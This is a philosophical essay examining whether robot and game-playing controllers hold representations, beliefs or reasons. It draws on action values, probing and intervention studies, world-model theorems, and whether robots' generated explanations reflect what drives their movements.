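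Millikan thinks that such representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal can use a pure description or a pure goal only if it can combine one with the other. That requires some capacity for inference, which the chicks don't need.

Her account fits a policy-only controller quite well, since such a controller goes directly from the camera image to a movement. A value-based controller compares action values before producing a movement, and one could regard this comparison as a very simple practical inference. The values would then be descriptions, and the rule of taking the highest one would serve as a goal, although nothing in the robot represents that goal.

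Millikan could reply that the robot's values resemble an animal's perceptions of opportunities for action, such as a path it could take or an object it could grasp. She counts these perceptions as pushmi-pullyu representations too, because representing opportunities would be pointless if the animal never acted on any of them. By this standard, even the value of 0.60 for a direct grasp is a pushmi-pullyu representation, although the robot usually pushes instead.

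However, calling action values pushmi-pullyu may not distinguish them from other representations. Millikan's theory belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a representation is about through its biological or learned function. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations are. Reading action values as predictions at least explains why the controller corrects a value when the reward is lower than expected.

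### The case for no content

Radical enactivists deny that skilled movement depends on representations. Two of them, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, hold that someone can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. They think nobody has satisfactorily explained how a state's content could drive action, and they prefer to explain such skills through the reactivation of earlier responses. An enactivist could point out that engineers can describe every step from the camera image to the push as arithmetic, without mentioning what 0.81 represents.

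Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, reply that enactivists have too narrow an idea of representation. Enactivists have in mind something like the cells in a frog's eye that philosophers call "fly detectors", which respond to small, dark, moving dots in front of the frog. A value estimate instead stands in for the reward that an agent can expect, and it depends on what is rewarding for that agent. Sugar, for example, is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat. Rusanen and colleagues call value estimates goal-directed representations, and say that the measure of their success is reward, not whether they depict the world correctly.

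They also point out an irony. Reinforcement learning has its roots in behaviourism, which tried to rid psychology of mental representations, but in the 1990s neuroscientists adopted it to explain how brains represent value.

Rusanen and colleagues mainly discuss planning systems that estimate the value of situations, but their argument also applies to action values. It shows that something could be a representation without being a detector, but not that action values are representations. An enactivist can agree that action values are not detectors and still deny that they are about anything. Rusanen and colleagues themselves say that philosophers have no adequate account of how such states get their content.

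They also separate values from the world more sharply than they need to. On their view, a planner's predictions concern a formal environment that the algorithm specifies, not real hands and leaves. If the same were true of action values, the robot's 0.81 would not be about real mugs, and it would be hard to see how the mug on the table could be part of the robot's reason. But QT-Opt received a reward only when a real gripper was holding a real object. Training adjusted its values to fit what happened in those grasps, so it seems natural to treat the values as being about such grasps.

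### How a value can be wrong

A better argument for content is that values can be mistaken. Suppose a robot has two actions that are each truly worth 0.5, and that each estimate is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. There are four equally likely combinations. In three of them, at least one estimate is 0.6, so the higher estimate is 0.6. In the fourth, both are 0.4. The average of the higher estimate is therefore:

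¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.55

Each estimate is correct on average, but the robot acts on the highest one, which is too high on average because choosing the highest favours overestimates. With ten such actions, the highest estimate would average almost 0.6.

In Q-learning this error spreads to earlier actions, because their targets include the highest estimate. With a discount of 0.9, an action that leads to this choice should be worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but its average target will be 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. Engineers can reduce the error by training two separate sets of estimates, choosing the action with one set and taking its value from the other. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the second set's estimate of the chosen action will average 0.5, the correct value.

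The overestimate does not reduce the robot's reward when it chooses between the two actions, because both earn 0.5 on average. Its estimate can therefore be wrong even though it could not have chosen better. This counts against the claim that reward is the only measure of success for a value estimate. Defenders of representation can cite this case, and enactivists have to explain it.

Q-learning corrects each action value by measuring how far it is from its target. An enactivist might object that a shoe also gradually comes to fit a foot, and nobody thinks an ill-fitting shoe misrepresents the foot. But nothing in the shoe measures how badly it fits. The enactivist can still insist that the standard of correctness belongs to the engineers who wrote the update rule. That is consistent, but it leaves out a simple explanation of why the controller changes its values as it does.

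An action value could predict either the reward the robot will receive or the reward it would receive if it always continued in the best way. Suppose that after a push, the exploring robot makes a useless movement one time in ten, which ends the trial without a reward. Its pushes are then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.729. The stored 0.81 is too high under the first interpretation but correct under the second. The second fits the update rule better, because the rule's target always assumes the best next action.

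Engineers may also change what an action value represents when they stop the training. On Millikan's theory, a description is true if the world meets the conditions under which the system that uses the description does its job in the normal way. During training, the learning process uses the size of each value to calculate its targets. Once the weights are fixed, the controller uses only the order of the values, so doubling all of them would not change how the robot moves. For the choice to go well, pushing only has to be better than the alternatives. One could conclude that 0.81 now represents only how pushing ranks among the available actions. But Millikan ties a representation's function to its history, so a follower of hers might say that the number keeps the content it had during training.

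### Knowledge as prediction

Some researchers in reinforcement learning think predictions of this kind can represent much more. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, proposes that all knowledge consists of predictions about what one would perceive if one acted in certain ways. On his analysis, to know that my keys are in my pocket is to predict that I will feel them if I put my hand there.

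Ring wants artificial agents to store such knowledge in general value functions. These work like ordinary value functions but can predict signals other than reward, such as whether a touch sensor will respond. One prediction can build on others, so the functions can form layers. In Ring's thought experiment, twelve layers take an agent from raw pixels and touch signals to something like knowledge of doorways, rooms and floor plans.

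If Ring is right, the robot's action value of 0.81 is a small piece of knowledge, though only about reward. A robot that also predicted what its cameras would show after a push would know more about mugs and be closer to a planning controller.

Ring's hypothesis is very strong, and people sometimes seem to know things without making the matching predictions. Someone whose hand is numb may know that her keys are in her pocket without expecting to feel them. Ring could reply that she would feel them if her hand were normal, but that prediction relies on a further fact about her hand, which needs its own analysis. He also accepts that his view makes all knowledge private, so that "the cat is on the mat" is ultimately about what the speaker and her listeners would observe. One can reject this and still think that some predictions are knowledge, which is all that the case for the robot's knowledge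 requires.

### Propositional or only describable

If 0.81 can be wrong, we can report it with a that-clause. The robot predicts that pushing will bring 0.81 in discounted reward on average, if it acts optimally afterward. Being able to report the state this way leaves open whether the state itself is propositional or we have merely found a proposition that describes it.

Glauer (2015), in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, distinguishes three readings of "propositional". On the representational reading, a state is propositional if it involves a sentence-like representation. On the conscious-availability reading, it is propositional if the person is aware of its content and can put it into words. Similar questions about format and about what an agent can state arise for propositional reasons. On the semantic reading, which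 Glauer finds in Stanley's work, a state is propositional if our reports of it mention a proposition. The robot's action value is clearly not propositional on the first two readings, but it may be on the semantic one.

Glauer thinks the semantic reading implies very little about what is inside the knower. He compares propositions to the numbers we use in measurement. We say a pole is five metres long, but the number five is not part of the pole. Similarly, we can use a proposition to pick out a psychological state and work out what it will cause, although the state has no propositional content. Not every feature of the measuring system carries over to what we measure. 28 is twice 14, but air at 28 °C is not twice as warm as air at 14 °C.

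A that-clause can mislead us in the same way. The sentence "The robot predicts that pushing will bring reward because the mug is near the edge" includes a clause about the mug's position, but nothing in the action value corresponds to that clause. Glauer also warns that mappings between propositions and a system's states are easy to find, since we could use propositions to describe even the course of the sun and the stars. So we learn something about the robot only if we specify which relations between propositions match relations between its states.

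Some logical relations between propositions match causal relations between the robot's states. If pushing has a value of 0.81 and a direct grasp 0.60, it follows that pushing has the higher value, and the robot pushes because it compares the two values. If the mug won't slide on a rubber mat, it follows that a push won't bring it to safety, but the value-based robot has no states related in this way. A that-clause that mentions only the expected reward therefore describes the robot fairly well, while one that mentions edges and sliding describes the robot's situation.

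The value also differs from an ordinary belief in how it can be wrong. If an action is worth 0.81, a stored value of 0.80 is almost right, but the proposition that the action is worth exactly 0.80 is false. The value is therefore like a map, which can be more or less accurate, though we can still say that it places the action's worth at about 0.8.

*Know-how and non-propositional intentionality* (2018) holds that practical knowledge is not propositional because we evaluate it for reliable success rather than truth. This knowledge is an ability refined through reflection, and the chapter presents it as uniquely human, so the account isn't meant to cover robots. If we applied the same test to the mug robot, its ability to lift mugs would be non-propositional. But its value estimates can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not it succeeds, so a non-propositional skill could depend on states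 that are at least a little like beliefs.

### Thoughts with parts

If the waiter can think that the mug is near the edge and that the plate is chipped, we would expect him to be able to think that the plate is near the edge and that the mug is chipped. The philosopher Gareth Evans called this the generality constraint. Roughly, anyone who can think that one thing has a property must be able to think that anything else she can think about has it, and that the first thing has any other property she understands. Someone who couldn't do this would not have grasped "near the edge" as something that can be true of different objects.

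A single number has no parts to reuse in this way. The value of 0.81 comes from one push followed by a grasp that succeeds 90% of the time, but two preparatory movements followed by a grasp that always succeeds would also be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The two cases can't be distinguished from the number alone, and it has no separate component about edges that could be reused for a plate.

In a simple table of values, each row stands for a whole situation and each column for an action. The value 0.81 is in the row for a mug near the edge and the column for a push. The value for a direct grasp shares that row, so one might object that 0.81 doesn't stand alone. But the row for a plate near the edge need not have anything in common with the row for the mug, and what the robot learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. A neural network may represent situations in a more structured way,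 but that would be a fact about how it calculates the value.

Philosophers usually take the generality constraint to be about concepts, and knowledge-how may not need concepts. Bartels and May, in *What a Theory of Knowledge-How Should Explain*, accept that all knowledge is propositional in the semantic sense, but propose that knowledge-how differs from knowledge-that because it is not conceptual. On their account, having a concept involves being able to respond to different aspects of the same thing depending on further information, and to treat a property as belonging to a category such as colour or shape. Their example is Alex, a grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg. When Alex saw a green, round object, he could give its colour or its shape, depending on which the researcher asked about.

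The value-based mug robot fails this test. It assigns one value to each movement in a given situation and can't use further information to switch to another aspect of the mug. A vision-language-action model that reached for the green cup or the tall cup, as instructed, would do something more like what Alex did, provided that the instruction actually determined its choice.

Bartels and May think a person can know a proposition without having the concepts we use to state it. They discuss DF, a patient with brain damage who could not match the angle of a slot by sight but turned her hand correctly when she posted a letter through it. Josefa Toribio argues that DF cannot entertain a proposition about the slot because she can't perceive its orientation. Bartels and May reply that only a conceptual grasp of the proposition requires her to perceive the orientation, and that the bodily information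 guiding her hand gives her a non-conceptual grasp. On this view, a robot could also know propositions without having concepts. However, it is not clear what the non-conceptual grasp adds to DF's ability to post the letter.

Their proposal does explain why such knowledge might be hard to transfer. An experienced waiter who moves to a restaurant with taller cups may fail to balance them if he relies only on his trained movements, but he may do better if he thinks of them as a kind of cup that needs a certain technique. The value-based robot can't adapt this way when the mugs change, though more training might help.

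Glauer objects that Bartels and May have changed the subject from what people know to how their cognitive systems work. Bartels and May deny this in their reply, *Preparing the Ground for an Empirical Theory of Knowing-How*. They leave open what kinds of representation support conceptual abilities, and say that the difference between conceptual and non-conceptual abilities may not match any difference in representational format. If so, the absence of sentence-like representations doesn't show that a robot lacks concepts. To tell whether it has them, one would have to find out what it can do with the information it has.

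### Splitting the total

Even if 0.81 is a prediction, one might deny that it could be a reason, because a total doesn't show which considerations counted. If someone asks the waiter why he moved the mug and he says it was the best thing to do, he has given his verdict without the reasons for it. The robot's value seems to be a verdict of this kind, based on no considerations that the robot could have weighed.

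Engineers can partly answer this objection with reward decomposition, which means storing a separate value for each source of reward. Suppose they deduct 0.10 for the time a push takes, and nothing for a direct grasp. The values are then:

Q(push) = 0.81 for lifting − 0.10 for time = 0.71

Q(grasp) = 0.60 for lifting − 0 for time = 0.60

The robot still pushes, but splitting the value into lifting and time shows why. Pushing scores 0.21 higher on lifting and 0.10 lower on time. If the time penalty for a push were 0.25, pushing would total 0.56 and the robot would grasp the mug directly.

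The parts add up to the total because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This works only if every part is calculated using the same next movement, the one with the highest total. If the part for time were calculated as if the robot always made the quickest movement, it would be the value for a robot that behaves differently from this one.

Splitting the value can also distinguish actions with the same total. When engineers deduct 1 for every fall, a risky grasp and a safe but clumsy one can both total 0.20, with the risky grasp having 0.60 for lifting and −0.40 for falls, and the safe one 0.20 and 0. If a push avoids all falls, the −0.40 becomes the largest difference between pushing and the risky grasp. Someone who says that the robot pushed because the mug might fall could then point to a number that represents the penalty for falls and helped cause the push.

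This works only if the controller uses the separate values to choose. If it adds them up before comparing movements, changing one of them can change what the robot does. Engineers could instead train a second network to split the scores of a finished controller. The split might be accurate, but deleting the second network would not affect the robot's movements, so the separate values would not have guided them. QT-Opt's network produced a single value that combined lifting and time.

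Decomposition also separates only the considerations that engineers have built into the reward. Without a deduction for falls, there would be no separate value for them. Each separate value is still a total, so the −0.40 could come from a 40% chance of a fall with a deduction of 1, or from a 20% chance with a deduction of 2. It would also be the same whether the mug was likely to fall because it was near the edge or because the table was slippery. The waiter's reason was that the mug was near the edge and might fall. The separate values can represent the expected deduction for a fall, but if anything in the robot represents where the mug is, it must be in the network that calculates those values.

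## Whether trained networks contain more than values

A value network like QT-Opt's takes a camera image and a candidate movement and outputs one number. The image passes through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. Training adjusts the network only to make the final number accurate. But a network can hardly score pushes well without extracting some information about where the mug is, so its activations may carry information that the score leaves out. The same could be true of a policy-only controller. Researchers look for such information with probes and interventions, and the two methods support quite different conclusions.

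### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a fact off a network's activations. To find out whether the mug robot's network registers that a mug is near the edge, engineers would run it on thousands of images, record the activations of one layer and label each image "near" or "not near". They would then train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability:

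p(near) = σ(w · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, c is a constant, and σ (sigma) is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers keep probes this simple because a powerful enough probe could find the mug in the raw camera image, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

Even a simple probe can succeed for the wrong reason, for example by recognising scenes from its training data. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies how a vision-language model judges hazards on construction sites and doesn't involve a robot, guards against this by keeping both images of each of its 355 pairs in the same part of the data. The probe is therefore tested on scenes it wasn't trained on.

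A probe that passes such checks still shows only that the information is present. Suppose all the tables in the mug robot's training had a dark border. One activation in its network tracks the mug's distance from the edge and another tracks how dark the surface under the mug is, but the later layers use only the second. A probe could then detect almost perfectly whether a mug is near the edge, even though the robot pushes mugs because they stand on something dark. Davidson had the same problem with Larry, whose wish for a soda would have justified his trip to the barber but didn't cause it.

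To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change its activations while it is running and observe what it does. Altering the activation for distance would leave the robot's score for a push at 0.81, but altering the one for darkness might lower the score to 0.50, and the robot would then grasp the mug directly. Such interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change will disrupt almost any network. A good experiment therefore compares the effect of the change with the effects of changes of the same size in random directions.

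### A plan inside a game-playing network

The most thorough study of this kind, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), examines a network that learned to play the video game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by actor-critic training on 900,000 levels, without being given a model of what its moves do, and then solved 97.3% of new levels. It has an output that estimates value, but this serves only for training. The network makes whichever move its policy output ranks highest, so it is by design a policy-only controller.

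Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would track, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever. For each square, their simplest probe received only the 32 activations at the matching place in the network. They measured its success with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect probe and is high only if the probe finds most of the pushes and raises few false alarms. In the middle of the network's three layers, the probe for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe that received the contents of the square instead of the activations scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Even with the neighbouring squares as well, it reached only about 0.4. The network, not the probe, must therefore have calculated where the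 boxes would go.

The researchers drew these predictions on the board as arrows, which formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of calculation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box. A few rounds later, a longer route replaced it. When the researchers added a wall across a route, a new route appeared, but when they removed a wall, the network often missed the shortcut. They held the player still for the first five steps of a level to give the network more time to calculate. The routes became more accurate, and the network solved levels it otherwise failed.

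Bush and colleagues then intervened in levels they had designed with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long route in 90–99% of levels, compared with 28–34% when they added random patterns of similar size. Getting the player to push a box the long way was harder, and worked in 56–81% of levels, compared with 4–32% with random patterns. So the network's information about its future moves helps to determine them.

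These results weaken conclusions based only on a controller's design. A network built without a model may, in effect, predict the results of its actions and choose accordingly, which is roughly Butlin's condition for acting for reasons. Bush and colleagues also found some signs of planning in a network of a different design, but left open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban suits planning unusually well because its rules never vary and the network's input includes the whole board.

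The network stores its plan more like a map with arrows on it than a list of coming moves, such as "left, left, up". When the researchers probed for such a list, the probes did only a little better than probes that received the raw board. The pattern for "left" is the same at every square, so it can be combined with different places in a way that a single action value cannot. Someone who thinks that acting for reasons requires propositional content, but not sentences, could find that content here, because each arrow can be right or wrong and we can report it with a that-clause.

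It is less clear that the plan supplies a consideration that the network acts in light of. A plan is about what one will do, and the waiter's plan to slide the mug inward isn't his reason for sliding it. But the later parts of a plan can be reasons for the earlier ones. The player steps to the left of a box in order to push it right, and pushes it right in order to get it to the target. The interventions changed the route and the player's steps changed with it, so one might say that the player stepped left because this route leads the box to the target.

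The consideration that seems most like a reason is that the first route would have blocked the corridor, but the case that the network represents this is weaker. Bush and colleagues write that the network appears to "realize" it. Their evidence is that the decoded route changed in examples they inspected, whereas they tested the arrows on thousands of levels. A search that drops any route it can't complete would produce the same change without representing what was wrong with the route. To settle this, researchers would have to find a state that represents the blockage and show that altering it brings the first route back.

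Two other facts count against crediting the network with beliefs and intentions. It was trained for a single goal, so there is no evidence that it could use the same predictions for a different one, such as keeping a box off a target. It also still formed routes in levels from which the researchers had removed the player. A person can idly work out how to get a sofa up a staircase without intending to move it, and forming routes with no player to carry them out looks more like this than like having an intention.

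### Models recovered from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who knows which action it would choose for each goal can work out how its environment responds to its actions, without looking inside its network. They conclude that the agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design and training.

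The theorem applies to agents that take a goal as an input. A goal may be to bring about some state at the next step or eventually, or to do several such things in order, and the number of things is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer a choice, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. An agent meets the theorem's condition up to depth n, with failure rate δ (delta), if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

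The goals that reveal a robot's model are those that offer it a choice. Suppose a robot will make ten grasps at a mug near the edge, and someone puts the mug back each time. Engineers give it the goal that either at most five grasps succeed or more than five do, and its first movement commits it to one of these outcomes. If each grasp has a 60% chance of success, the chance of at most five successes is about 37%, so a perfect robot commits itself to more than five. When the engineers change the dividing line to six, the chance of at most six successes is about 62%, so the robot commits itself to that instead. The engineers can infer from this switch that a grasp succeeds about six times in ten, without having watched one.

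An imperfect agent gives less exact information. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a grasp with a 60% chance of success and a robot with a failure rate of 0.1, this is 0.73 at a depth of 2, which is useless. It falls to 0.23 at a depth of 11 and to 0.07 at a depth of 101.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities stay the same, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Kitchens violate the last assumption, since a robot can't restore a broken mug. They also assume that the agent observes the complete state and never chooses at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes these two assumptions and shows that the result also holds for less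 general agents.

The theorem still excludes many robots. It doesn't apply to the value-based mug robot or to QT-Opt, because each has only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step, because its choices would fit any probabilities. Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee can be too loose for rare events. If one push in a hundred knocks a mug off the table, the error at a depth of 101 could be about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. A robot could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the mug might fall, which was the waiter's whole reason for moving it.

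The researchers tested a simplified version of their procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The researchers didn't apply the procedure to a robot.

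An agent does not necessarily use a model that can be recovered from its behaviour. Someone could reconstruct much of a city's street map from a list of the best first turn from every address to every other, but a driver who looks up each turn on the list never consults a map. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

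This bears on the controller that takes its goal as an input and has no separate model. If it is general enough, one could infer from its choices that pushing moves mugs. But that fact might be spread over its responses to many goals, or the controller might use a single prediction about pushing. Putting the rubber mat on the table would show which is the case, since a controller that uses a single prediction would have to correct it only once for all its goals.

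Whether this difference matters depends on one's theory of belief. An agent that chooses well for many different goals has essentially the dispositions that Stalnaker's conception requires, however it stores what it has learned. An intellectualist who accepts that conception could therefore use the theorem to support crediting general agents with beliefs. The theorem would not give a follower of Davidson the same support, because on Davidson's view the belief must cause the movement, and the theorem leaves open whether any single state does.

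The main theorem recovers how the environment actually works, so it can't reveal an agent's mistakes, such as a robot's false belief that the table is slippery. In a variant, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does well according to its own model, and the procedure then recovers that model, including its errors. But this assumption presupposes that the agent has a model, so the variant can't show whether a robot has one.

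### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If people can learn something from a network, one might infer that the network knew it. *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best case for this inference. AlphaZero is a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, using rules that its programmers supplied.

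Schut and colleagues looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same position, and calculated a direction that separates the two. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human play. They also strengthened concepts inside the network to check that this affected its choice of moves.

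Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that exemplified the concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. The sample was small, and the players might have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style. But if the concepts explain the improvement, the network had learned something general enough to help in positions the players hadn't studied.

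That doesn't show that AlphaZero had knowledge-that. People learn facts from things that know nothing, as when a botanist learns from tree rings that there was a drought. The grandmasters may not have learned a fact either. They studied examples and then chose better moves, which is how Ryle thought people pass on skills. An intellectualist could answer that each player now knows that a certain kind of move is a way to improve a certain kind of position. Even then, the player may have been the first to turn AlphaZero's practice into a belief.

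The intervention is better evidence than the teaching. If strengthening AlphaZero's concepts changes its moves as expected, then they help to guide its play, whereas a tree's rings record the drought but don't guide the tree. This makes the concepts more like a player's grasp of a strategic idea. They still differ from ordinary beliefs because AlphaZero uses them only to win.

Skill at chess also doesn't seem to require the concepts that people use to explain it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a network that plays at grandmaster level. Their probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. The deeper layers may have lost this information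 or may carry it in a form the probes can't detect, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a network lacks a concept.

### Probing and steering vision-language-action models

The networks that now control many robots began as models of images and text, so there is some reason to expect them to contain facts about cups and tables. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares such a network's internal units with its representations of words, and finds units associated with ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening these units while the network was running changed how the robot moved without retraining the network, both in simulation and with a physical robot arm.

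The result shows that states associated with a word can guide a robot's movements. But speed and direction don't explain why a robot moves. The waiter might walk faster when someone plays livelier music without acquiring a new reason for carrying the mug. Steering would be better evidence about reasons if it changed what the robot treats as a fact about the scene. If engineers altered a state that represents the mug as near the edge, and the robot then left the mug alone, the case that it had been acting on the mug's position would be much stronger.

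A network can also contain information about the scene that doesn't affect how the arm moves. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could decode a model's grounding, the link between the words of an instruction and the things in view, with over 99% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the fault they were investigating lay later in the network, in the part that produces actions. This might help explain why some models in the LIBERO tests made the same movements whatever the instruction was. Such a model resembles someone who hears a request for the green cup and absent-mindedly takes the usual one. He may well know which cup was requested, but that knowledge isn't his reason for taking the one he did.

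*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) introduces a way to measure this loss. The robot answers a question by choosing between regions of the scene, and the researchers train a probe on every layer to detect the correct answer, even when the robot chooses the wrong one. They compare the best probe in the vision-language part of the model with the best one in the action expert. If the answer is easy to decode in the first part and hard to decode in the second, the model probably had the information but made little use of it in moving the arm. This gives the intellectualist a reason to ask which part of a robot is supposed to know something, since the part that could answer a question might not be the part that controls the gripper.

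The opposite mistake is to take a probe's success as evidence that the robot keeps track of how a task is going and adjusts accordingly. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, while it works. Such a monitor can be useful to an operator whether or not the robot uses what the probe detects.

Researchers can find out which internal states carry the effect of an instruction by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose a robot is told to pick up the green cup in one run and the tall cup in the next. If copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second sends the arm to the green cup, that layer carries the difference between the instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies this method, called activation patching, to the action-producing parts of π0.5 and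 GR00T N1.7. It also describes a study of five such models, which found that averaging activations over the different parts of the input destroys information that the actions depend on, even though the averages allow an accurate reconstruction of the activations.

Most of these probes test for facts about the present scene or the task. A robot that pushes a mug because the push will move it to safety would also need a state that represents what the push will do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a probe that could test for such a state. Its weights depend on the movement under consideration, whereas an ordinary probe uses the same weights every time. The same activations could then yield one prediction for a push and another for a direct grasp. The paper suggests that a model could develop this ability to predict without a separate world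 model.

The rule that assigns weights to movements in such a probe could itself contain much of the knowledge of how mugs behave. Richens and colleagues similarly complain that, with probes in general, it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. To help find out, researchers could again intervene, changing the activations so that the probe predicts that the mug won't slide, and then see what the robot does. If it stopped pushing both when its goal was to lift the mug and when its goal was to clear a space, the prediction would be the robot's own, and would be guiding the arm much as a belief about sliding guides the waiter.

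## Whether a stated explanation gives the reason the robot acted on

Some robots generate sentences before or while they move. If such a sentence gives the reason for the movement, anyone can read what the arm is responding to without probing the robot's network. But a robot could also generate a sensible sentence while something else guided the arm. Engineers can investigate this by deleting or rewriting the sentence, which they couldn't do with a waiter's thoughts, and watching what the arm does.

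### SayCan and the sponge

An early system of this kind was SayCan, which Google researchers built for a robot working in a kitchen. A person might tell the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" As Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, point out, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one in the room. SayCan therefore chooses from a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". A language model estimates how likely each description is as the next step in response to the request. A learned value function estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill in its present situation. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

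score of a skill = p(description | request) × p(success | situation)

It then adds the description to the text that the language model receives, and repeats the process until the chosen step is "done".

The estimate of success closely resembles the action values in the mug example. In training, a skill earned a reward of 1 if at least two of three people who watched a video agreed that the robot had done what the description asked, and 0 otherwise. Without a discount, the expected reward is the chance of success. SayCan uses these values to choose a skill, but a separate policy trained by imitation can then move the arm, which makes the robot value-based when it selects a skill and policy-only when it carries it out.

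For the spilled drink, suppose the language model gives fetching the mop a score of 0.6 and fetching the sponge 0.3. The value function gives the robot a 0.1 chance of fetching the mop successfully and a 0.9 chance with the sponge. The products are:

mop: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

sponge: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

Being able to get the sponge only partly explains why the robot fetched it. The language model alone would have sent the robot for the mop, so the chances of success explain why it fetched the sponge instead. But the robot also had a 0.95 chance of picking up an apple, and it passed that up because the language model gave the step a score of only 0.01, for a product of about 0.01. The robot would have gone for the mop if its chance of success with the mop had been above 0.45, or if the sponge's language score had been below about 0.07.

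SayCan is more promising than the mug robot on Davidson's theory because its language score and its estimate of success can vary separately. If the person asks for a snack instead, the language score changes, but the estimated chance of picking up the sponge stays the same. The success estimate is therefore a bit like a belief that the robot can use for different goals. However, the belief Davidson's theory calls for would be that fetching the sponge will help with the spill. If anything in SayCan reflects that belief, it is the language score, which combines what the person wants with what sponges are good for. Engineers can't lower the part of the 0.3 language score that reflects how well sponges absorb liquid without changing the rest.

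The numbers also don't show the considerations behind them. The mop's score would be 0.1 whether no mop was in sight or the mop was too awkward to grip. A waiter who uses a sponge because he can't find a mop has a more specific reason than that using the mop would probably have failed.

Ahn and colleagues describe SayCan's output as a "fully explainable sequence of steps". A sequence such as "find a sponge, pick up the sponge, bring it to you" explains what the robot is going to do, but not why it chose the sponge. The system also picks each step without first working out the later ones, so we can't assume that it found the sponge in order to pick it up.

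### Robots that write before they move

In SayCan, the sentences come from a fixed list, whereas embodied chain-of-thought lets a robot compose its own. In chain-of-thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a vision-language-action model to do this before every movement. The model first restates the task and writes a plan, then names the current subtask and a simple movement such as "move left". Next it writes where the gripper and the objects are in the camera image, and then it outputs the movement itself.

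The explanations in the training text were a language model's guesses at why people had moved a robot arm. Zawalski and colleagues started with 60,000 recordings of people operating the arm by remote control, none of which contained explanations. One program described each scene, another located the objects, and a third converted the arm's next few movements into a phrase. Gemini, Google's language model, then used the instruction, the scene description and these phrases to write a plan and briefly explain each step.

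A robot's explanation of its movement can be true even if the explanations it was trained on were invented. A new waiter might hear an invented explanation for the restaurant's routine and follow the routine for that reason from then on. But the robot learned to produce text that would make sense of a movement, and such text would look the same whether or not it described what was guiding the arm.

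In tests with unfamiliar objects, instructions and arrangements, the model succeeded 28 percentage points more often than a similar model without reasoning. The reasoning model was much slower, because it had to generate about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) per step instead of seven. Zawalski and colleagues report that people could correct the robot by editing its reasoning, which suggests that the text had some influence on the arm.

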